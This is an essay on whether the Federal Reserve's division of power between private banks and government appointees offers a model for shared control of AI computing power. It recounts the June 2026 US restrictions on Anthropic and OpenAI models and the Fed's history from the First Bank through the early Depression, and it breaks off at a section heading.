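# The Federal Reserve as a Precedent for Sharing Control of AI Computing Power Between Government and Industry

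## What would shared control of AI computing power mean?

Compute is the specialised chips, and the time on them, that companies use to train and run AI models. In the United States, the companies that buy compute mostly decide for themselves how to use it. A compute-allocation body would have the power to decide who gets large amounts of compute, how much, and on what conditions. No such body exists. The AI industry and government appointees could share control of one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a powerful institution that already has a split of this kind.

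### Why anyone can allocate compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. During training, chips run the algorithms over the data to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to useful values. Training takes more compute than any other stage of development. After training, the developer runs many copies of the model for its customers, which also takes chips.

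Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, compete for compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Under this pattern, which researchers call a scaling law, performance on the training task improves predictably as the number of training operations rises. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of the 2024 paper, reports that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Those figures are almost three years old, but companies still have the same reason to compete. A chip that one company is using is unavailable to its rivals, and manufacturers cannot quickly make more, whereas anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost.

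Compute's physical nature also makes it governable. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips working together in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. They can also measure the computing power there, because each chip performs a known number of operations per second and exchanges data with other chips at a known speed. Sellers and governments can withhold chips. Governance is also easier because a handful of companies, and often just one, dominate each of several steps in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the making of fabrication equipment.

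Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" to mean the ability to influence who builds which AI systems, and when. A government might subsidise chips for public-health research or for universities that cannot afford them. Several countries might pool their chips in one joint project. More ambitiously, a government or an alliance would buy a large stock of chips, called a compute reserve, and release them faster or slower to set the pace of the whole field. Heim and colleagues also describe a technical form of shared control, which they call speculative. Several parties would hold cryptographic keys to a "start switch", and a risky training run could begin only if enough of them signed. They compare it with the electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

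Controls on compute would not reach every dangerous model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed human experts with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A rule strict enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most chips, which holds only as long as extra compute makes models more capable.

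### Chips and finished models

Control over computing power applies before a model exists, while control over access determines who may use a finished model. The two require different powers and different judgments.

Most frontier developers keep their model weights on servers they control or rent, and customers send requests to them. This lets a developer cut off any customer, or all of them, within hours, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. Khawam (2026) starts from this loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and concludes that export restrictions on such models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because anyone who downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it.

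Controlling access and allocating computing power also involve different kinds of decisions. An official who controls access decides whether a given user can use a given model safely, and approving one hospital seldom means refusing another. An allocation body would divide a limited supply of chips, so any chip it gave to one developer would be unavailable to the others. Its industry members would be deciding how many chips their own companies and their competitors received.

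### The Federal Reserve and the question it raises

The Federal Reserve sets short-term interest rates, supervises banks and lends to them in a crisis. It consists of twelve regional Reserve Banks and a seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington. Private commercial banks hold the Reserve Banks' stock, and the President appoints the governors with the Senate's consent. Governors and Reserve Bank presidents sit on the committee that sets monetary policy. Nobody appears to have published a plan to copy the whole structure for AI, though several proposals borrow parts of it.

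Splitting control makes it hard for either side to take over the institution. A President who wants cheap credit before an election has to deal with officials he did not choose, and bankers who want lenient treatment have to deal with a public board. But when two sides share a decision, each can blame the other if it goes wrong. Dividing control of an AI body could therefore make it independent, or it could leave nobody responsible for its decisions.

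"Independent" can mean two things. Political independence is freedom to decide without direction or threat of dismissal from elected officials. Industry independence is freedom to decide without direction from the firms that the decision affects. Accountability, which is distinct from both, means that an identifiable person or body must explain the decision and faces consequences for it.

A hypothetical case shows how political independence, independence from industry and public accountability differ. Suppose Congress created a compute board, let the five largest frontier developers elect all its members, and barred the President from removing any of them. The board would have complete political independence but no independence from industry. It would also have no public accountability, because only the companies that gained from a bad decision could punish the members for it. If Congress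 then let the President dismiss members at will, voters would have someone to blame, but the board would lose its political independence, and its members might still favour the firms that elected them.

Economists and lawyers call that last failing regulatory capture, which means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private industry body that would write binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Thomas notes that capture could begin with the definition of "frontier developer". Companies already in the body would have a motive to shape that definition to suit themselves, because it would determine which companies bear the cost of the rules and which get to vote on them. He would therefore leave the definition to the government supervisor. Heim and colleagues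 expect that centralising control of compute would lead companies to attempt capture and give officials new opportunities for corruption. Several of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion of bias for that reason "healthy".

### The restrictions of June 2026

In the summer of 2026, the American government twice decided who could use a frontier model, without a standing institution for making such decisions. Both cases concerned access to finished models, not the supply of chips, but they are the closest the country has come to dealing with shared control of AI computing power.

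On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on AI security. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (through the Department of War) and the federal cybersecurity agency (through Homeland Security) were to lead the work, in consultation with three White House offices and the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency was to determine which models the framework covered. The order did not define "covered frontier model," as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted.

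A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times and officials had not objected. Then Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, called administration officials and reported that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, and the President agreed with him.

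The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut the models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

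Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It also conceded that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious such a bypass is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

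The order's legal basis was export control, a power that Congress gave the Commerce Department with foreign sales in mind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power blog identified the order as an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The essay also noted that the law has not settled whether answering a foreigner's request to an AI model counts as an export. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, described the order as a significant new use of the power. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which do review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global reported that he denied a phone call had prompted the decision and said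 it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he said that another part of the department handled assessments.

The government lifted the restrictions in an equally improvised way. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for their foreign employees. Everyone else remained shut out, and Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government dropped the remaining controls on June 30, and access to both models returned the next day.

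While the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on June 26, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default".

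From then on, accounts differ on who was deciding. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview went to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. In early July, a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a general launch. A White House official rejected the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

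The official cited the June 2 order as barring any mandatory licensing, but the order says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. Another clause preserves the powers departments already hold by law. Commerce had used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order.

Critics on both the left and the right therefore describe the result as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank hostile to this President, warns that he could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in. That example is hypothetical, and the think tank allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American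 Innovation, also found an involuntary de facto licensing regime.

The two June decisions do poorly on independence and accountability. They had no political independence, since the White House took part in both. Their independence from industry is in doubt because calls from other companies came just before the order against Anthropic, and Kessler's denial does not settle how much those calls mattered. Responsibility was also unclear, even though no one had designed a body to share it. Commerce signed the order against Anthropic, but its export chief attributed the risk assessment to another part of the department. In OpenAI's case, the White House said the company had been free to choose all along.

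The government has since added some structure. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not release it. The text was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) outlined what outsiders could not know about it, including which models it covers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. The Director of National Intelligence chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the task force agreed on dates for safety commitments with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls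 and aims to convene an independent committee of its board. The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and none of the commitments concerns who gets compute.

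## How is power divided inside the Federal Reserve?

Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to govern the central bank and has amended it many times. The officials who restricted two companies' AI models in June 2026 had no statute written for that purpose. According to the Federal Reserve's guide to its own structure, the Board of Governors oversees the Reserve Banks, which deal with banks day to day. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets monetary policy.

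Private banks' formal rights are mainly in the Reserve Banks, where they own the stock and elect most of the directors. The power this gives them depends on the rights attached to the stock and the authority of the directors.

### What member banks own

National banks, which have federal charters, must join the Federal Reserve System. Each must subscribe for stock in its district's Reserve Bank when it opens for business or face a penalty, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 3*, a copy of the banking statutes. Banks with state charters may choose whether to join.

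The Federal Reserve's *Section 5. Stock Issues; Increase and Decrease of Capital* requires a member bank to subscribe for Reserve Bank stock equal to 6 percent of its own capital and surplus, which is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus funds the bank has set aside. The bank pays half at once, and the Board can call for the other half. The bank may not sell the shares or pledge them as collateral. It must buy more if its capital grows and give some back if its capital shrinks. A bank that winds itself up gets back what it paid in, plus a small allowance for the time since the last dividend, up to the shares' book value, so nobody can make a capital gain on the stock.

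The dividend is also capped, so it doesn't rise when a Reserve Bank has a very profitable year. Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 7. Division of Earnings*, smaller banks receive 6 percent a year on the stock they have paid for. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets, a threshold that rises with inflation, receive 6 percent or the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, whichever is lower. A hypothetical small bank with $1 billion in capital and surplus would subscribe for $60 million of stock, pay in $30 million and collect $1.8 million a year. A large bank with the same capital would collect $1.2 million if the Treasury yield were 4 percent.

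The Reserve Banks may together keep a surplus of up to $6.785 billion. Anything they earn beyond that, after expenses and dividends, goes to the Treasury. If a Reserve Bank closed and its debts were paid, its member banks would get the face value of their shares and any dividends due, and the rest would also go to the United States.

Each member bank has one vote in its Reserve Bank's elections, however much stock it holds, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company usually vote in proportion to their shares. When one holding company owns several member banks in a district, only one of them may vote. Teitelbaum (2020) reported that the New York Reserve Bank, the most important of the twelve, had more than 70 member banks and a policy of not disclosing how much stock each one held. This policy concealed which banks collected the largest dividends, but the voting rule prevents any bank from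 becoming a controlling shareholder.

The stock therefore works more like a compulsory membership deposit that pays interest. The St. Louis Fed's *Who Owns the Federal Reserve Banks?* similarly explains that holders lack the control and financial interest that come with common stock in a profit-making company. The main power that membership gives is the vote for directors.

### Nine directors in three classes

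Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, who serve three-year terms. Section 4 of the Federal Reserve Act divides them into three classes and sets the rules for each.

| Class | Seats | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Limits on ties to banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | None in Section 4; they may be bankers |
| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | May not work for a bank or sit on its board |
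| C | 3 | Board of Governors | The public | As for Class B, and may not own bank stock |

Member banks thus elect six of the nine directors, though only three of the six may be bankers. The other three, the Class B directors, are supposed to represent the public, with attention to agriculture, commerce, industry, services, labour and consumers, but farmers, unions and consumers have no vote in choosing them.

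The Board sorts a district's member banks into three groups of similar capital, and each group elects a director to one Class A seat and one Class B seat. Every bank may nominate one candidate for each class, and voters rank the candidates. A candidate with a majority of first choices wins. If nobody has a majority, second choices are added to first choices, and then lower choices if necessary.

A banker can take a Class A seat only if banks in his own bank's size group nominated and elected him. Each bank has one vote, so in a single district-wide election, a large number of small banks could fill every seat. Votes in proportion to stock would give the seats to the few largest banks. Congress prevented both outcomes by giving each size group its own seats.

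The governors choose the chair and deputy chair of each Reserve Bank's board from among its Class C directors. The chair must be a person of "tested banking experience" and reports regularly to the governors as their official representative. The governors therefore need someone who knows banking well but no longer works for a bank or owns shares in one, which means candidates have to be vetted. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that Reserve Banks were inconsistent in how they searched for directors and reviewed candidates' stock holdings (Campbell, 2026, *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials*).

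### How a Reserve Bank gets its president

The directors' most important task is choosing the Reserve Bank's president, who runs the bank and may vote on interest rates. All nine directors took part until 2010, when Congress excluded the three Class A directors through the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. The Class B and Class C directors now appoint the president for five years, and the Board of Governors must approve the appointment.

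If those six directors decide by majority, a candidate for president needs four votes, so the three directors elected by the banks and the three appointed by the governors each need at least one vote from the other group. The governors must also approve the candidate. Member banks can therefore help block a president they dislike, but they cannot install one over the governors' objection.

The governors also keep some power over a Reserve Bank president already in office. They may suspend or remove any Reserve Bank officer or director, provided they immediately give the cause in writing, according to the statute on the federal government's GovInfo site. The provision does not list which causes are sufficient.

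The approval power attracted attention in late 2025 because the presidents' terms, which all end together, were due to expire in February 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested requiring presidents to have lived in their districts for three years, and some observers feared that the administration wanted wider changes. Ma (2025), in *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*, explained that a Board with a majority of Trump appointees might have used its approval power to reshape the group of presidents. On December 11, 2025, earlier than usual, the governors unanimously reappointed eleven of the twelve presidents. The twelfth, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, had already announced that he was leaving. The vote put off the next round of reappointments by five years, although the removal power remains.

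### Which body makes which decisions

Only the governors make supervisory policy. They write rules for banks, and the Act forbids them to let a Reserve Bank set policy for supervising bank holding companies and the other financial firms the governors oversee. Reserve Bank staff do much of the examining, applying the governors' policies. An examiner may therefore work for a corporation in which the examined bank holds stock.

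Congress also tried to keep the governors at a distance from banks. They serve fourteen-year terms, and while in office they may not own stock in a bank or serve as an officer or director of one. According to the Federal Reserve's text of Section 10, they may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving office unless they served a full term. No two governors may come from the same Reserve Bank district. At least one must have experience working in or supervising small community banks, so the public side must also include someone who knows the industry.

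The Reserve Banks and the Board of Governors share control over lending to banks, but the Board has the final say. A Reserve Bank makes the loans, and its directors must treat member banks impartially. The directors also set the discount rate, the interest rate a bank pays on such a loan, but this is "subject to review and determination" by the Board, according to GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The Board treats the resulting rate as its own decision, and the Federal Reserve's *Annual Report 2014* includes discount rates among the Board's policy actions for the year.

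The Board can also suspend a member bank's access to Federal Reserve loans if the governors judge that the bank is making undue use of credit, for instance to finance speculation in securities or property. They must first give the bank reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. This is the power in the Act most like refusing to supply a company with chips. Congress gave the decision to the governors, not to the directors elected by banks, although the chair of a Reserve Bank must report any undue use of credit and make a recommendation.

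Emergency lending, which can reach borrowers other than banks, normally requires the votes of five governors. If fewer than five are in office, all of them must agree. In an extreme emergency, if the available governors cannot reach the others, as few as two can approve a loan, provided the Board can demand repayment at any time. Since 2010, the Treasury Secretary has also had to approve each emergency programme (Katz and Miran, 2024, *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*). The Federal Reserve then decides who qualifies and on what terms. Katz and Miran consider those choices political because they favour some borrowers over others.

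The Reserve Banks do most of the operational work. They hold banks' accounts, move cash in and out of circulation, process payments and run the Treasury's checking accounts. They also collect reports on business conditions in their districts. Each Reserve Bank's directors appoint its staff, but the governors must approve the staff's pay.

The FOMC controls most monetary policy. It directs the Federal Reserve's purchases and sales of securities, mainly government debt, which influence interest rates and the supply of credit. Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee*, a Reserve Bank may not trade on its own initiative or refuse to trade when the committee tells it to. But the governors alone set the interest rate that Reserve Banks pay on the balances banks keep with them, which is now a main tool for steering short-term rates.

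The committee must meet at least four times a year, and its chair can call a meeting or any three members can request one. The members' right to request a meeting may matter more than it used to. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, is reducing how often the committee votes on interest rates, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

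### Counting to seven

The FOMC has twelve votes. The seven governors and the president of the New York Reserve Bank each have one. The other eleven presidents share four votes, which rotate each year within fixed groups. Cleveland and Chicago share one, so each of their presidents votes every other year. The remaining nine Reserve Banks form three groups of three, and each of their presidents votes one year in three. All twelve presidents attend the meetings and join the discussion whether or not they have a vote.

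The Reserve Banks' boards of directors formally elect these five representatives. The bankers who serve as Class A directors take part, so they help decide which presidents vote even though they may not help choose a president. In practice this gives them little influence, because the seats rotate and only presidents and first vice presidents, all approved by the governors, are eligible.

If every member votes, a simple majority decides, and the governors and the five presidents vote as opposing blocs, the result depends on how many governors are in office.

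| Governors in office | Total votes | Governors against presidents | Governors the five presidents need to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | Governors win 7–5 | 2 |
| 6 | 11 | Governors win 6–5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | Tie 5–5 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | Presidents win 5–4 | 0 |

When the Board is full, seven united governors can always outvote the five presidents. Five united presidents need two governors to join them to win, and with only one they reach a 6–6 tie. A tied proposal would ordinarily fail, which helps whichever side wants to leave interest rates unchanged. If the Board has two vacancies, united governors can only tie with united presidents, and with three vacancies they lose.

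A governor whose term expires stays on until a successor takes over, but a seat becomes vacant when a governor resigns, dies or is dismissed. In November 2026, Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, counted four governors remaining from the Biden years: Jerome Powell, Michael Barr, Philip Jefferson and Lisa Cook, whom President Trump was trying to dismiss. Irwin expected the incoming Democratic Senate to block any replacement it considered too close to the White House. If three of the four left and the Senate confirmed nobody, the five voting Reserve Bank presidents could outvote all the remaining governors, and officials whom no President had appointed would control the committee.

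Control of the Board takes fewer votes than control of the FOMC. Four governors are a majority of a full Board, enough for most of its business, including approving a Reserve Bank president. The same four would need three more votes for a majority on the FOMC. The Act staggers the governors' terms so that no more than one expires in any two years. A President who filled only those regular openings would appoint two governors in four years and four in eight, reaching a Board majority only near the end of the eight years. Early departures have often sped this up. At the time of Irwin's count, Trump's appointees could hold at most three seats, so one more would have given them a majority of the Board but not of the FOMC.

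These calculations assume that each President's appointees vote together, which they may not. Ma points out that the unanimous reappointments of December 2025 suggest that three governors Trump had appointed also voted for them. One was Stephen Miran, who was on leave from his post as a White House economic adviser.

The chair has one vote, like every other member, but by law presides over the Board and is its "active executive officer", subject to the Board's supervision. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, warned that few explicit rules govern how the Board runs itself. She thought this could lead to a power struggle between Warsh and Powell, who remained a governor after his time as chair.

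### How far a member bank's vote reaches

A member bank has only limited, indirect influence over interest rates. It helps elect one Class B director, who cannot work for a bank. That director is one of six who choose the Reserve Bank's president, and the governors can reject their choice. In most districts, the president holds one of the twelve votes on monetary policy one year in three. The Reserve Bank also sets a discount rate, but the governors can overturn it. The member bank has no vote on the rules it must follow and no claim on profits beyond its dividend.

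Banks have more power over who holds office. Class B directors make up half of the group that picks a Reserve Bank's president, so the governors cannot choose one alone. The choice can matter a great deal later, because five presidents voting together decide the outcome when a full Board splits 4–3 or 5–2. Bank-elected directors also hold two thirds of the seats on each Reserve Bank's board, which oversees the bank's operations and appoints its staff. Private influence on policy is therefore indirect, and it is greatest when the governors disagree or seats on the Board are empty.

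Katz and Miran see much more private control than this. They describe the Reserve Banks as corporations that local banks, nonprofits and companies control "without democratic legitimacy". They have a point about the elections, since the public has no vote in them. But "controlled" is too strong, because the governors must approve the Reserve Banks' presidents and can remove their officers, and the Reserve Banks must follow the FOMC's orders when they trade in the markets.

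As a remedy, they would nationalise the Reserve Banks, let state governors choose the directors, and give all twelve Reserve Bank presidents a vote at every meeting. In exchange, the President could dismiss members of the Board at will. The Reserve Bank presidents would then hold twelve of the committee's nineteen votes, enough to outvote a Board wholly loyal to the White House. The Federal Reserve's division of votes can restrain a President only if someone else chooses some of the voters, and under this plan that role would pass entirely from private banks, the regulated industry, to elected state officials.

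## Why was the Federal Reserve split, and did the split last?

Private banks help choose Reserve Bank presidents because of a bargain Congress struck in 1913, but they have little say over interest rates because Congress rewrote much of that bargain in 1935. Before 1913, the United States had tried two central banks with both private and government owners, and neither lasted more than twenty years.

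### The First and Second Banks of the United States

Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Each was a private, profit-making company in which the federal government took a fifth of the shares, according to *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* (Humpage, 2023). Each held the government's deposits, lent it money and competed with ordinary banks for customers. The government sold its shares in the First Bank in 1802, so that bank had no public owner for its last nine years.

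The government had little control over either bank, even while it owned shares. The First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. At the Second Bank, the President appointed five of the twenty-five directors and could remove them, while stockholders chose the other twenty, according to the history in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary who proposed the First Bank, wanted "a private not a public Direction" to keep it politically independent. He thought private directors could resist a government that urgently needed money, and that people would distrust a bank if they suspected politicians of running it.

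The independence of the First and Second Banks of the United States depended on charters that elected officials had to renew. Both banks collected state-chartered banks' paper notes through tax payments and then presented them for gold and silver. This limited how much the state banks could lend, and they complained of unfair competition from a privileged rival. In 1811 Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against renewing the First Bank's charter. Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He then won re-election easily, and the charter ran out in 1836.

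Although President Jackson could appoint only a fifth of the Second Bank's directors, he ended the bank by vetoing the renewal of its charter. The board's private majority protected the bank's daily decisions from him, but also made it easy for him to attack the bank as a tool of the rich. The Reserve Banks also started with charters that would expire, which the economic historian Gary Richardson (2026) lists among the main features of the 1913 design.

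### How private bankers handled the Panic of 1907

For decades before 1913, the United States had no central bank. Banks kept only a fraction of their deposits in cash, so a rush of withdrawals forced them to cut lending. A bank with a 20 percent reserve requirement and no spare reserves might have to shrink its deposits by five dollars for every dollar it paid out. Country banks kept much of their reserves on deposit in New York, where large banks lent the money to stockbrokers. Every autumn, farmers needed cash for the harvest, so country banks withdrew their money from New York, which tightened credit and in bad years led to a panic.

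The nearest thing to a central bank was the New York Clearing House, a private association through which banks settled what they owed one another. In a panic, a member could pledge sound loans to the Clearing House and receive certificates that other members accepted in place of cash. Existing members decided who could join, and they excluded trust companies, their more lightly regulated competitors. By 1903 the city's trusts had about as much in assets as its national banks. Clearing houses elsewhere, notably Chicago's, treated trusts better.

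In October 1907 speculators tried to corner the stock of a copper company and failed. Depositors then ran on banks with ties to the speculators. Most of these banks belonged to the Clearing House, which found them solvent and arranged loans for them. The Clearing House refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company because it was not a member. Knickerbocker stopped paying its depositors on October 22, and runs on other trusts followed. By the time the Clearing House announced certificates on October 26, banks in the interior were already pulling their reserves out of New York.

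J. P. Morgan, the most powerful private banker of the day, organised much of the rescue. He and other bankers inspected the trusts' books and decided which ones to save, and he raised about $100 million in all. To rescue a brokerage firm, he arranged for US Steel to buy a rival steelmaker, after President Theodore Roosevelt assured him that the deal would not lead to an antitrust case.

Knickerbocker reopened in 1908, which suggests to Humpage that it had been short of cash but probably solvent. If so, the Clearing House, an industry body, had denied emergency credit to a sound competitor of its members. The members may not have wanted to harm Knickerbocker, but the Clearing House had no duty to outsiders, and its decision hurt depositors across the country who had no say in it.

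### The bargain of 1913

After the panic, reformers largely agreed that banks should pool their reserves in an institution that could lend in emergencies, but they disagreed about who should run it. Senator Nelson Aldrich, a Rhode Island Republican close to Wall Street, drew up a plan at a secret meeting with New York bankers on Jekyll Island, Georgia. His National Reserve Association would have had fifteen regional branches and a national board on which bankers held 39 of the 45 seats (Jaremski and Wheelock 2024, *Theodore Roosevelt, the Election of 1912*). The President would have appointed the association's governor, but only from a list that the member banks supplied.

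The 1912 election ended Aldrich's plan. Roosevelt split the Republican vote by running as a third-party candidate against his successor, William Howard Taft. Woodrow Wilson won the presidency with less than 42 percent of the vote, and his Democrats, whose platform opposed both Aldrich's plan and any central bank, won both houses of Congress. Jaremski and Wheelock conclude that a united Republican Party would probably have won the presidency and Congress, and that any central bank it created would have looked more like Aldrich's. The Republican split therefore helps explain why the government has such a large role in the Federal Reserve.

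The Democrats were divided too. Carter Glass, the Virginia congressman who drafted their bill, distrusted both Wall Street and Washington. He proposed fifteen to twenty regional banks that local bankers would own and run. Their only federal supervisor would be the Comptroller of the Currency, who already oversaw national banks. Wilson insisted on a public board as a "capstone". William Jennings Bryan, his Secretary of State and the party's leading populist, wanted the government in control, and Wilson needed the votes Bryan could bring.

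Glass accepted the board and agreed that the new currency would be an obligation of the federal government, not of the regional banks. In exchange, each Reserve Bank would set its own discount rate, and its member banks would elect most of its directors. Congress also lowered the reserves that national banks had to hold and gave bankers a Federal Advisory Council to advise the Board.

Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on December 23, 1913. The Treasury Secretary chaired the seven-member Federal Reserve Board, which also included the Comptroller of the Currency and five presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate. Thirty-seven cities applied to host a Reserve Bank. Three Wilson appointees chose twelve, the most the law allowed, and kept New York's district geographically small, apparently to limit its influence in the system.

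### Did Congress set out to create an independent central bank?

The majority in *Trump v. Cook* placed the Federal Reserve in a long American tradition of central banks that Presidents do not control. Political scientist Sarah Binder and investment manager Mark Spindel, who have written a book on Congress and the Federal Reserve, dispute that account in Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*. They argue that legislators combined regional banks with a Washington board to satisfy competing factions, and that such compromises were "the price of enactment".

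Jeong, Miller and Sobel (2009) conclude that the Federal Reserve's independence came from compromise and that nobody had designed it. In *Political Compromise and Bureaucratic Structure*, they used Senate votes to estimate what each senator wanted on the main questions of structure. They found that the final bill differed markedly from what the senators representing the competing groups had originally preferred.

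The membership of the first Board also fits this view. Its chairman was the Treasury Secretary, whom the President could dismiss at will. A Congress determined to keep the President away from monetary policy would probably not have chosen that arrangement. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, stressed Wilson's insistence on "governmental control" of banking. *The Supreme Court and the Supreme Fed*, a libertarian commentary in Mises Wire that is hostile to central banking, reprints the passage.

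However, there is some evidence that the Federal Reserve was also meant to be insulated from politicians. The five appointed members of its board had fixed terms, and the President could remove them only for cause. Richardson counts this insulation among the aims of 1913. Ideas also had some influence, since bargaining alone does not explain why the factions settled on this particular arrangement. Humpage reports that Wilson wanted the banking system to mirror the country's federal system of government.

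Binder and Spindel have the better account of 1913. Congress included some protection from politicians, but it split the system because each faction feared that someone else would control it. The designers of a compute-allocation body therefore cannot treat the 1913 Act as a tested way to secure independence. Jeong, Miller and Sobel offer a different lesson, that a compromise among groups with selfish short-term aims can still insulate an agency from all of them.

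### Who was in charge from 1914 to 1933?

The head of each Reserve Bank was at first called its governor, the usual title for the head of a central bank. According to Richardson, Komai and Gou's *Banking Act of 1935*, the founders saw the system as a confederation of twelve autonomous banks under loose supervision. Each bank bought and sold securities for its own account, partly to earn income for expenses and dividends.

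During the 1920s the Reserve Banks realised that their separate trades were disturbing markets across the country. Five of them formed a committee in 1922 to trade together, and the next year it came under the Board's general supervision. In 1930 a conference of all twelve Reserve Banks replaced the committee. Under both arrangements, any Reserve Bank could refuse to take part.

The Board's powers were in dispute. The 1913 Act allowed it to review the Reserve Banks' discount rates, which Richardson and colleagues describe as a power to reject a rate but not to impose one. Binder and Spindel (2013) note in *Monetary Politics* that Board members disagreed about whether they could initiate rate changes or securities purchases.

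Because the law was unclear, much depended on personalities. Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon, who chaired the Board from 1921 to 1932, played a limited part, and Benjamin Strong of the New York Reserve Bank took the lead on securities trading. Other Treasury Secretaries were more active. Glass, who held the post for a time, later said it had given him too much influence over the Federal Reserve (Richardson and Wilcox, 2024, *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent*).

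Voluntary cooperation broke down during the Great Depression. In early 1932 the Reserve Banks bought securities on an unprecedented scale, and the economy seemed ready to recover. That summer the Banks quarreled, the expansion stopped and the slump resumed. During the national banking crisis of February and March 1933, several Reserve Banks refused to take part in joint purchases or to lend against other Reserve Banks' assets. The 1913 Act had given the Board power to compel such lending, so a gap in the law cannot fully explain the breakdown.

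### Did the split make the Depression worse?

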